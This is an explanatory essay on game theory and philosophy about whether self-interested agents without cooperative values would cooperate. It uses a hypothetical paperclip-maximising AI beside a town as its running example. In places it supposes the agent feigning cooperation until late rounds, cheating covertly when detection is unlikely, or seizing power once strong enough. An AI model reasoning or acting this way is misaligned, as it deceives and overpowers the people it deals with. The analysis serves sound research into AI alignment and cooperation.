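# Whether long-run self-interest can produce cooperation without cooperative values

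## The question and the ideas it rests on

Long-run self-interest is the pursuit of one's own goals with attention to distant as well as immediate consequences. Philosophers, economists and, more recently, AI safety researchers have asked whether it is enough to produce cooperation. The question is whether an agent that cares about no one else, but reasons well about the future, would treat others fairly because doing so serves its own goals. If it would, a further question is whether that conduct amounts to what ethics requires.

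One example illustrates most of the difficulty. An agent that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible (a stock example in writing on AI, though decimals of pi would do as well) runs a factory beside a town. The townspeople own the power station and have agreed to supply the factory with electricity. In return, the agent has agreed to keep its operations off their farmland, which has iron ore under it. The agent cares about the electricity but not about the farmers.

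Suppose that keeping the agreement yields 10 million paperclips a year for twenty years, or 200 million in all. Seizing the farmland yields 50 million at once, but there is then an even chance that the town cuts the power for good and production stops. If the town can't cut the power, the enlarged factory makes 15 million a year for the same twenty years. The expected total from seizure is 50 + ½ × 300 + ½ × 0, which is also 200 million, so the agent has no preference. If the town were slightly more likely to cut the power, the agent would keep the agreement, and if it were slightly less likely, the agent would seize the land, even though its goal is the same in both cases.

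Some AI safety researchers treat a version of this case as a practical matter. They worry about a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers or the public want it to have. They propose to offer such an AI money or computing power in exchange for honest work or for evidence of its own misalignment, as the news outlet Transformer reported in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told the outlet why an AI might otherwise try to seize power: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." *Being honest with AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the idea that agents with different goals need not be in conflict. It adds that people's promises to an AI may carry little weight, because the AI is badly placed to check what people tell it.

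### Final goals and instrumental reasons

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The factory agent's only final goal is paperclips. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps to reach a final goal. The agent's reason for wanting electricity is instrumental, as is any reason it has to keep its word. Cooperative values, which the factory agent lacks, are final goals that give weight to others' interests or to keeping agreements for its own sake.

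An agent without cooperative values can still cooperate. Cooperation means acting so that all parties do better than if each took its immediate best option, whatever their motives. An agent can also lack cooperative values without being hostile. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligent machines, attributes the threat from a machine with strange goals to indifference, not malice. The factory agent takes no pleasure in ruining a farmer, but it gives the farmer's loss no weight in its decisions.

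It is sometimes unclear whether an agent has cooperative values. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, separate three routes by which greater intelligence might lead to kinder conduct: direct instrumental motives, lasting benevolent dispositions, and valuing human welfare for itself. An agent with only instrumental motives has no cooperative values, while one that values human welfare for itself does. Dispositions are harder to classify. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it, so it adopts a new final goal of honouring its earlier commitments. That agent starts without cooperative values and acquires one for instrumental reasons.

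"Reasons well" also needs a definition, because some philosophers build moral insight into the idea of reason. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that this man may be irrational in some deep sense, but says he could still be an excellent planner. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the standard formal version of this idea. The agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the plan with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. This definition fits any ranking of outcomes, kind or unkind. The paperclip sum above is one example, with paperclips as the utility.

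### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have a standard way to set out the factory agent's temptation. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess and so convict the other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With the factory and the town as players, and the agent's payoff first in each cell, they look like this:

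| | Town supplies power | Town cuts power |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent leaves the land alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent seizes the land** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the town supplies power, the agent gets 3 by keeping its word and 5 by seizing the land. If the town cuts the power, the agent gets 0 by keeping its word and 1 by seizing the land. The agent therefore does better by seizing the land, whatever the town does. The town likewise does better by cutting the power, whatever the agent does. So both break the agreement and each gets 1, when each could have had 3.

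An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a single play of this game, the only equilibrium is for both sides to breach. Mutual good faith is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by cheating.

The numbers have to cover everything a player cares about. If the agent felt some guilt about the farmers, its payoff of 5 would shrink, and with enough guilt the game would stop being a dilemma. The two players' numbers can be in different units, such as paperclips for the agent and harvests for the town, because the argument doesn't require comparing one side's payoff with the other's.

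The players don't have to be selfish in the everyday sense. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds. Each values a dollar spent against global warming at 2, whoever spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give a dollar to the climate, each counts 4 units of good, and if both spend it on their own streets, each counts 3. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first counts 5 and the second counts 2. The funds are in a prisoner's dilemma even though both are altruistic and their causes differ only slightly. "Self-interest" in this debate therefore means the pursuit of whatever final goals an agent has. A paperclip maximiser that would scrap itself to increase paperclip production is self-interested in this sense.

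Much of the disagreement about whether self-interest favours cooperation is about whether real situations have these payoffs, which is a question of fact. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) takes up a suggestion to model relations between humans and advanced AI as an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation gives each side a higher payoff than exploiting the other does. Replacing both 5s in the table with 2s produces such a game. Mutual good faith is then an equilibrium even in a single play, but mutual breach is one too, so each side has to be sure enough that the other will act in good faith.

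The table covers one encounter, but the town and the factory will still be neighbours next year. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. An unending run of 3s, starting this round, is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. With a factor of 0.5, the same run is worth only 6. Axelrod calls the weight of expected later dealings in a present choice "the shadow of the future".

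The discount factor can also stand for the chance that there is a next round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash pointed out this equivalence in comments on a draft of Flood's report. For the factory agent, the chance of a next round probably matters more than patience does. The agent may care about paperclips in the year 3000 as much as paperclips today, but still expect to have its own power station within three years. After that, it has nothing more to gain from the town's goodwill.

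### Three claims

Arguments about self-interest and cooperation often slide between three claims:

- Cooperation can be rational for an agent without cooperative values, in the sense that it serves the agent's final goals better than the alternatives do (the rationality claim).
- Capable agents of this kind will in fact choose to cooperate (the behaviour claim).
- What they choose will match what ethics asks (the ethics claim).

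The rationality claim is about possibility, so one sound example would establish it. The example would have to specify a situation, a final goal and a list of options, and show that keeping the agreement serves that goal better than the other options. It is harder to determine how wide the range of such situations is, and whether it includes those in which one party is much stronger than the other.

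The behaviour claim needs more, and a distinction from the debate about power-seeking AI helps to explain why. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help a wide range of agents to reach their goals from the claim that those agents are likely to pursue it. He remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, showing that cooperation would benefit an agent does not show that the agent will cooperate. The objection to inferring pursuit from usefulness therefore applies to optimists about cooperation as well as to pessimists about power-seeking.

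Thorstad's explanation of the gap doesn't apply to the factory agent, which by stipulation has no scruples to weigh against the money, but other explanations do. The agent may miscalculate or fail to maximise as textbooks assume, or there may be several equilibria. The folk theorem, a family of results about endlessly repeated games, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation but also a great many other outcomes. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that a player must then work out which equilibrium to play. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons. That narrows the gap, but such an agent is equally more likely to recognise a true reason to cheat. Good evidence for the behaviour claim would be the conduct of capable agents whose goals an observer knows independently, especially when they could defect and get away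 with it.

Testing the ethics claim requires a moral standard independent of the agent's interests, since otherwise the two match by definition. The informative cases are those where the agent's interests and the standard might conflict. The factory's waste may poison a village downstream that has no power station and nothing to sell. The agent may cooperate with the town, but on terms that leave the town barely better off than it would be with no deal. The agent's incentives may also change. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and serves human welfare because that is currently the best way to do so. Once it expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate, its conduct changes at once. Years of good behaviour before then would be poor evidence for the ethics claim.

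### Two theses about intelligence and goals

Much of the recent writing starts from two theses that Bostrom set out together. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, an excellent planner could have making paperclips as its only final goal.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources. An observer may therefore be able to predict some of the means an agent will pursue without knowing its final goals.

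*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but notes that the thesis is narrower because it concerns only intelligence and final goals. The thesis counters the hopeful argument that a clever enough agent must come to care about others, but it leaves open how the agent will treat them, which also depends on instrumental reasons. A shopkeeper who cares only about profit may be scrupulously honest, and the thesis gives no reason to expect otherwise.

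Instrumental convergence bears on behaviour more directly, and theorists have tried to derive power-seeking from it, but it does not settle the matter either. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) allows for exceptions to convergence, especially in game-theoretic situations, where what other agents do may depend on this agent's goals. Bostrom also concedes that other powerful agents complicate the picture in ways nobody fully understands. The factory agent has reason to want both the ore and the electricity, and the list of convergent means includes both.

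Some writers reject orthogonality itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This objection only partly applies to Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what is possible in principle. He adds that the thesis does not make any particular combination of the two easy to build. If the objection is right about the agents people will actually create, agents like the factory's will be rarer, but the question of what such an agent would do is unchanged.

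### What each kind of evidence can show

Game theory fits an agent without cooperative values better than it fits people, since a payoff table can list everything such an agent cares about. A proof establishes what follows from stated payoffs, information and patience, but those premises may be wrong. Tarsney objects that theorems about power-seeking rest on substantial assumptions about the agent's goals or its surroundings, and so give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of both. The same objection applies to theorems about cooperation. Models of conflict, and of trade with a stronger party, add detail such as the losses from a fight or the rate at which one side grows. They can show which quantity the answer depends on, such as the town's chance of cutting the power in the example above, but someone still has to estimate that quantity in the real world.

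The ethics claim depends mainly on philosophical argument, because we can't measure what ethics requires. Such argument can also expose a bad inference, as Thorstad's distinction does, but it is a poor way to estimate how often a given situation will arise.

In laboratory experiments, people make real choices, and the experimenter controls their monetary payoffs but not their final goals. Subjects feel sympathy and have a sense of fairness, so the rate at which they cooperate is weak evidence about the factory agent. A change in that rate when the experimenter lengthens the game is better evidence, because it isolates their response to the future.

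A programmer can write a simple artificial player whose only objective is its score. Such a player has no cooperative values, but it may be too simple to stand in for a capable reasoner. Large language models reason far better, but they learned from human writing, which is full of cooperative values. Transformer reports that researchers disagree about how coherent such systems' goals are, if they have any. When a language model keeps a bargain, an observer cannot easily tell whether it calculated that doing so would benefit it or imitated the cooperation in human writing.

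Cases outside the laboratory, such as dealings between rival states or between traders, have the high stakes and long horizons that experiments lack. But the participants' motives are mixed and hard to determine, and historians cannot rerun a war with different odds for the stronger side.

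## When patience makes cooperation pay

Because the factory and the town will meet again, each can base its actions on what the other did before. The simplest such strategy, grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other side defects and then defect forever. Suppose the town plays grim trigger and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the table above.

If the factory agent keeps its word every year, it gets 3 a year, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. If it seizes the land this year, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping its word is at least as good when

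3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The totals on either side of that threshold are:

| Discount factor | Keep the agreement | Seize the land |
|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 3/0.6 = 5 | 5 + 0.4/0.6 ≈ 5.67 |
| **0.6** | 3/0.4 = 7.5 | 5 + 0.6/0.4 = 6.5 |

The agent seizes the land when its discount factor, δ, is 0.4 and keeps the agreement when δ is 0.6. In both cases, seizing the land gains it 2 immediately and loses it 2 in every later year. But the later years together count for 0.67 times as much as the present year when δ is 0.4, and 1.5 times as much when δ is 0.6. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives the general rule that cheating isn't worthwhile if the one-off gain is no larger than the loss per round multiplied by δ/(1 − δ).

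A threshold of 0.5 is not very demanding. If the discount factor is only the probability of another round, 0.5 means that the two sides expect to meet twice in all. But if the agent is also impatient, that probability is multiplied by how much it values the future. An agent that values next year at 0.95 of this one, and sees a one-half chance of dealing again next year, has a discount factor of 0.475, which is below the threshold, so it cheats.

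The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the ore were worth 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 0.75. If the factory had a backup generator that raised its payoff under mutual breach from 1 to 2, the threshold would rise to 0.67. If the generator raised that payoff to 3, the agent would lose nothing if the town turned against it, and no amount of patience would stop it from breaching.

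Below a discount factor of 0.5, neither side can be relied on to cooperate in every round. Some cooperation is still possible with these payoffs, because the players can take turns exploiting each other. At a factor of 0.4, the player who is exploited first gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is worth 2.38. Refusing would lead to permanent defection, worth 1.67.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is one case of a much more general result. Every player has a floor, the payoff it can secure however the others play. In the table the floor is 1, because a player can always defect. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that two sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than its floor. A pair is feasible if some mixture of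 the cells in the table produces it. With three or more players, the proof requires a further condition, which lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment.

Those rewards matter because a threat only deters if the victim would carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma the victim would, because once the factory is going to defect for ever, cutting the power is the town's best reply. In other games punishing hurts the punisher too, and the victim may prefer not to do it. Earlier theorists had dealt with this by making the punishment temporary and threatening to punish anyone who failed to carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that patient players could solve the problem even when they discount the future.

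The theorem assumes that the players are patient enough, do not know of a last round, and can observe what the others did. It also assumes that the victim can still punish afterward, which is not true in games where the loser is eliminated.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) drops the assumption that players see each other's actions. They see only a public result that depends partly on chance. The theorem still holds if misconduct by different players produces different patterns of results, so that the others can tell who deviated. If dust on the fields could equally well come from the factory or from a rival's mine, the town doesn't know whom to punish.

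Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. Wolitzky gives the example of people who share a water source and can measure only its total pollution. Each person's effect on that measurement shrinks as the group grows, so if their patience stays the same, people eventually behave almost as if there were no future. Monitoring each person separately avoids the problem, but someone has to do the monitoring.

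### When partners change

An agent that deals with a different town every year doesn't have to fear retaliation from any one town it cheats, but it may still have reason to behave if the other towns hear what it did. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) extended the folk theorem to this situation. It shows that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community updates the labels systematically.

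Kandori also found that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation without labels, when agents know only what has happened to them. Each player cooperates until somebody cheats her, then defects against everyone she meets. Her victims do the same, so the number of defectors grows exponentially at first, and the defection eventually reaches the original cheat. But a player who has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread. The economist Glenn Ellison solved this problem by having the community restart cooperation from time to time, which makes the punishment milder.

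Wolitzky argues convincingly that these results are too optimistic about real societies. Suppose a small fixed share of the population defects no matter what. In a large anonymous group, one more defector barely changes how everyone else behaves, so a rational player might as well defect too. Average payoffs then fall close to those of universal defection, however patient the players are.

Recognising faces isn't enough to fix this unless the same pairs meet often. Gossip can be enough even when they don't, because partners who tell each other what they think of everybody else spread information about thousands of people quickly enough for punishment to matter.

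Gossip can also be false. Gaylord and D'Andria built a computer model in which agents truthfully shared blacklists of known cheats, and those who shunned anyone listed did better than the cheats. When a later version let cheats add their innocent victims to the lists, the cheats came out ahead because honest agents started punishing the wrong people. The optimistic result about gossip that Wolitzky describes applies to equilibria, in which nobody can gain by lying, whereas the honest agents in the simulation believed what they heard.

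Online markets have similar problems. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 retaliated against buyers who left bad ratings, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving bad ratings for buyers. A trader with a bad reputation can also register under a new name. One remedy is to make newcomers accept worse terms until they have a record to lose.

Mistakes are another difficulty, because a community that never forgives would eventually blacklist everyone. The economist Robert Sugden analysed a rule under which an offender regains good standing by cooperating a set number of times. If players are patient enough, this rule is also an equilibrium, and cooperation recovers after an error. Temporary punishment can also deter cheating. With the payoffs in the table, three rounds of mutual defection wipe out the gain from cheating at a discount factor of 0.6, and two are enough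 at 0.9.

*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) shows that a long horizon may not be enough to sustain cooperation when players can edit their own records. Suppose a player can delete entries. She can always show tomorrow the record she showed today, so her prospects never get worse. Cooperating lowers her immediate payoff, so she does it only when it improves her prospects by some minimum amount. Since her prospects have a ceiling, she will cooperate only a limited number of times.

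If a player values each round at 0.9 of the one before, the limit is some multiple of ten rounds, even if she expects to live for thousands. Players who live long enough therefore almost never cooperate. The same is true of players who can add flattering entries, if the entries are a noisy guide to conduct. Players with middling lifespans can sustain some cooperation under certain conditions, so longer lifespans may increase cooperation at first and then reduce it.

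Cooperation can be fragile even when records are honest. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which news of a defection travels through a social network. As the modellers gradually changed the conditions, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly went from everyone to no one.

### A known last round

Suppose the factory and the town both know that their dealings will end after year 20. In year 20 neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect, as they would in a single play. Both can foresee this in year 19, and nothing they do then will change it, so they defect in year 19 as well. The same reasoning applies to year 18, and so on back to the first year. Solving a game from its last move to its first in this way is called backward induction. Here it leaves mutual defection in every round as the only equilibrium outcome.

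The backward induction argument requires only a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds, not an exact end date, as the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Brian Skyrms pointed out in discussing Hobbes's reply to the Foole. Even if the limit is a million rounds and nobody expects to reach the last one, players who did reach it would defect there, and the argument runs backwards from that point. It requires common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the limit and knows that the others are rational, knows that the others know this, and so on.

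This is a lot to assume, and the conclusion is hard to believe. In a game of exactly a million rounds, two players who follow the argument get a million each when they could have had three million each by cooperating. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) noted in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that people in experiments do cooperate in games with a known end, and showed that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour could explain this.

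Suppose the town thinks there is a small chance that the agent plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Against a real tit-for-tat player, the town does best by cooperating until the final round. With two rounds left, cheating at once earns the town 5 and then 1, while waiting earns it 3 and then 5. An agent that doesn't play tit for tat therefore has a reason to act as if it did, so that the town keeps believing it might. Such an agent cooperates for most of the game without having cooperative values, then cheats near the end. An observer who watched only the early rounds could not tell it from an agent that has those values.

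A little doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. The same departure also makes possible every other feasible outcome that leaves the players above their floors. Fudenberg and Maskin found something similar for doubts about the other player. By varying the kind of irrationality the players suspect, while keeping its probability tiny, a theorist can recover every equilibrium of the endless game, including the uncooperative ones.

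Cooperation can also unravel slowly when players learn by trial and error. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Cooperation eventually died out, but some of it could flourish for long periods first. Nachbar also attributed the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to limits on which strategies could enter. Those limits removed the equilibrium in which everyone defects.

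### Good and bad equilibria

Even if there is no known last round, everyone is patient and all conduct is visible, permanent defection is still an equilibrium, just as mutual breach is when the game is played once. Patience makes other equilibria possible without ruling this one out.

Many of the other equilibria are lopsided. For example, the factory and the town could cooperate in odd years, while in even years the factory seizes a harvest and the town keeps supplying power. Any departure from this pattern brings permanent defection. At a discount factor of 0.9, the arrangement is worth about 39.5 to the factory and 15.8 to the town, compared with 30 each under fair dealing. The town still accepts it, because permanent defection would be worth only 10. Neither side can gain by departing alone, so this arrangement is an equilibrium, just as fair dealing is.

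A community can sustain worse exploitation than two players could on their own. Dal Bó's *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* models one player as a king and the rest as serfs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator loses 3. The serfs cooperate with one another and with the king, who defects against them. A serf who dealt only with the king would do better to defect too, getting 0 instead of losing 3. But doing so would also end cooperation among the serfs, and at a discount factor of 0.9 or more that threat is enough to keep each serf cooperating with the king. As in Kandori's model, third parties punish a deviation, but here the punishment protects the exploiter.

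The folk theorem therefore supports the rationality claim, since under the theorem's conditions an agent with no cooperative values can have sufficient reason to cooperate. It gives much less support to the behaviour claim, because it offers no reason to expect fair dealing rather than permanent defection or the harvest arrangement. It also does little to support the ethics claim, because an outcome only has to leave each player slightly above its floor, which is what a player gets when all the others try to minimise its payoff.

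### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player alone can enforce an unfair division. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could do this. An extortionate strategy fixes the ratio between the two players' average gains over the payoff from mutual defection. If the ratio is 3, the extortioner's gain is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

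The formulas in Chen and Fu (2023), *Outlearning extortioners*, give one such strategy for the payoffs in the table and a ratio of 3. A player using it cooperates with probability 9/13 after mutual cooperation and 7/13 after cheating a cooperator, and never cooperates after mutual defection or after being cheated.

If the town always cooperates with a factory that plays this way, the factory averages 3.73 a round and the town 1.91. If the town never cooperates, both average 1. Any change in the town's play that raises its own average raises the factory's by three times as much. A town that keeps changing its play to raise its own score will drift towards full cooperation, which is why Press and Dyson concluded that an evolving opponent's best response is to give in.

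Press and Dyson noted one exception, which is that an opponent can do better if it has a theory of mind and understands that the other player is also pursuing a strategy. The contest then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Holding out lowers the town's payoff by 0.91 a round and the factory's by 2.73, so the factory has the stronger reason to change its mind, if it can.

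Chen and Fu describe "unbending" strategies for holding out against an extortioner, which lower the extortioner's payoff as its demands rise. One type is generous, meaning that it accepts the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation. Suppose the town commits to a strategy that makes its own shortfall below 3 twice the factory's. If the factory insists on a ratio of 3, it averages 2.2 and the town averages 1.4. If the factory settles for equal shares, both get 3.

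The two analyses are consistent. Press and Dyson's extortioner keeps a fixed strategy while the opponent adapts, whereas Chen and Fu's unbending player keeps a fixed strategy while the extortioner adapts. In both cases, the player who adapts concedes. The outcome therefore depends mostly on which player can convince the other that it won't change its strategy, and the payoffs don't determine which player can do that.

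Extortioners also do badly against each other. When two meet, both end up with the payoff from mutual defection. Chen and Fu note that this may keep natural selection from favouring extortioners, particularly in larger populations. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) extends the case against them to populations where players interact with their neighbours.

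Experiments with people have had mixed results. Chen and Fu cite studies in which human players refused to cooperate fully with an extortionate computer program, which lowered their own payoffs and lowered the program's even more. But in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where the games were long and the subjects knew they faced a machine, more than half of the extortionate programs averaged higher payoffs than mutual cooperation would have given them. Resentment is presumably pointless against a program that can't be shamed or worn down. An opponent with no cooperative values would feel no resentment, so its resistance would have to come from calculation.

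### Whether intelligence helps

Intelligence may help players reach the good equilibrium, but it may not be enough. Clever players can see that permanent defection wastes most of the possible gains. They may also be better at detecting cheating, which would bring them closer to the conditions of the folk theorem. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that an equilibrium for two players is easier to compute in a repeated game than in a single play, although the advantage is less clear with three or more players.

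But both players have to choose the same equilibrium, and there are many good ones. Suppose the factory plans to take a harvest every even year while the town cooperates, and the town plans to cut the power every even year while the factory cooperates. In year 2 both defect. Each sees a breach of the pattern it was following and responds with permanent defection, though neither has miscalculated. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn of this kind of failure, in which each player picks an equilibrium a little better for itself and the combination is neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

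Some abilities make cooperation harder. Backward induction undermines it most when everyone is rational and everyone knows this, but does no harm among players who can't follow the reasoning or doubt that the others can. A quick learner that always plays the best response to what it sees is an ideal target for an extortioner. A player skilled enough to falsify its record removes the evidence others need to reward it.

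Learning from experience has not reliably solved the problem for machines either. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms, playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas, tended to settle on mutual defection even though better equilibria existed, so researchers designed algorithms specifically to find those equilibria. The standard algorithms were much simpler than a capable planner, so the results are weak evidence about how one would play. They do show that a player can get steadily better at raising its own score and still end up with the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

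Talking beforehand would help the factory and the town, and so would a precedent that both see as the obvious one to follow. Being good at planning doesn't guarantee that they will have either. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call this the problem of the "missing choreographer". When Wolitzky surveyed the field in 2022, he knew of no work on whether the problem gets worse in repeated games as the group grows.

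## Keeping agreements when breaking them would pay

Even if the factory and the town settle on fair dealing and the agreement holds for years, the factory will sometimes be able to break it and come out ahead, because nobody would find out or nobody could do anything about it. Philosophers have argued about such cases since Plato.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a Lydian shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges, who finds a ring that can make him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take over the kingdom. Glaucon argues that anyone with such a ring would have no reason to be just, since the benefits of justice come from a reputation for it. Socrates replies that injustice corrupts the soul, and that a corrupt soul is the worst misfortune a person can suffer. This reply gives the factory agent no reason to be just, because the agent cares about paperclips and not about its soul.

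In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes had a character he called the Foole raise the same challenge. The Foole holds that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it is to one's advantage, and his best case is one where the other party has already done its part. David Hume later described two farmers in this position. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. If the neighbour helps today, the first farmer will have nothing to gain by returning the favour, because his own harvest will already be in. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, and both lose their harvests.

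Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, treats the choice to keep or break an agreement as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move one after the other. The first player will refuse to deal with a partner who reasons like the Foole. The Foole therefore profits only from people who don't know how he thinks.

Hume's version of the challenge is harder to answer. His "sensible knave" accepts honesty as a good general rule but takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume thought knaves often overreach and give themselves away, but he admitted he had no argument to satisfy a man who felt no reluctance to commit treachery, and an agent without cooperative values would feel no such reluctance.

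### Hobbes's reply and what it leaves open

Hobbes answered the Foole by pointing out that nobody can survive a state of war alone. People need allies, and no alliance would knowingly admit or keep a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. He can stay only through other people's mistakes, and it would be foolish to stake his life on them. This is an early form of the argument from repeated dealings, with exile as the punishment.

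Hobbes's argument against the "Fool", who breaks agreements when it pays, works best when everyone knows the Fool is a cheat. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, distinguishes the overt Fool, who announces his policy, from the covert Fool, who hides it, and Fools with a long future from those with a short one. Someone with three months to live who can cheat on a contract undetected, and has a good use for the money, doesn't seem foolish to do so. The more interesting case is the covert Fool who expects to live for decades. The philosopher Gregory Kavka objected to Hobbes that even this Fool does well to cheat if the chance of discovery is small enough and the gain large enough.

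Suppose the factory can tunnel under the farmland and take the ore from below. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the town will cut the power for good if it ever discovers the tunnel. The factory gains 2 from a year of tunnelling, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If the town discovers the tunnel, the factory loses 2 in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3, and those losses add up to 18 after discounting. Tunnelling is therefore in the factory's interest if the chance of discovery is below 2/18, or one in nine.

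An agent that tunnels every year, with a 5% annual risk of discovery, will probably be caught within fourteen years. Its expected total is still about 37.6, compared with 30 for honest dealing. The economist Robert Frank has written that almost every merely prudent person will get caught cheating sooner or later. Even if that is true, cheating can still be prudent, because the agent has the proceeds from the years before it was caught.

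A more patient agent is easier to deter. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later years are worth 198, so a risk of just over 1% is enough to deter the agent.

Defenders of Hobbes have looked for other ways that cheating might harm the cheat. Robson argues that a cheat feels heavy guilt after the first few betrayals, then gets used to it, cheats more often and becomes more likely to be caught. Kavka considered a rule that permits cheating only at "platinum opportunities", where the gain is vast and secrecy nearly certain. He thought that someone who adopted this rule would lose the satisfaction of being genuinely moral, and would also tend to mistake lesser opportunities for platinum ones.

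The factory agent feels no guilt or moral satisfaction. Overconfidence could still harm it, but that is a reason to estimate risks carefully. The better an agent is at this, the less it needs a simple rule of honesty. These defences may well be right about most people, but they give little reason to expect honesty from a capable agent without human feelings.

Hobbes's reply has another gap, because some betrayals put the cheat beyond punishment. The Lydian shepherd needn't fear exile once he is king. Hobbes did discuss seizing a throne by rebellion, and he argued against it on the grounds that the rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed and that, if he does, he teaches others to do the same to him. Both reasons are judgments about what is likely among people, and Hobbes thought people were equal enough that the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. An agent far stronger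 than everyone around it could accept Hobbes's reasoning and still conclude that seizing power was in its interest.

### The Invisible Foole

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf imagined Hobbes's Foole wearing a more powerful version of the shepherd's ring. This Invisible Foole can also make himself look like someone else. He makes an agreement disguised as a neighbour, takes the benefit and vanishes, and the community punishes the neighbour. A thief with a stolen credit card number does something similar.

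Vanderschraaf's first answer is that the ring might stop working. Suppose people forgive an ordinary cheat once he has made amends, but never forgive anyone found to have cheated behind a false identity. If the chance of exposure in each period is high enough and people are patient enough, this rule is an equilibrium and the Foole does better to keep his word. Even a single use of the ring could be exposed in any later period of his life.

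More surprisingly, the Foole can lose by cheating even if the ring never fails and nobody ever identifies him. Nobody can punish him directly, but anyone who meets a cheat may, with some fixed probability, defect against everyone from then on. Distrust then spreads, as in the contagion that Kandori studied, until the Foole has nobody left to exploit. Vanderschraaf proved that this too is an equilibrium if people are patient enough.

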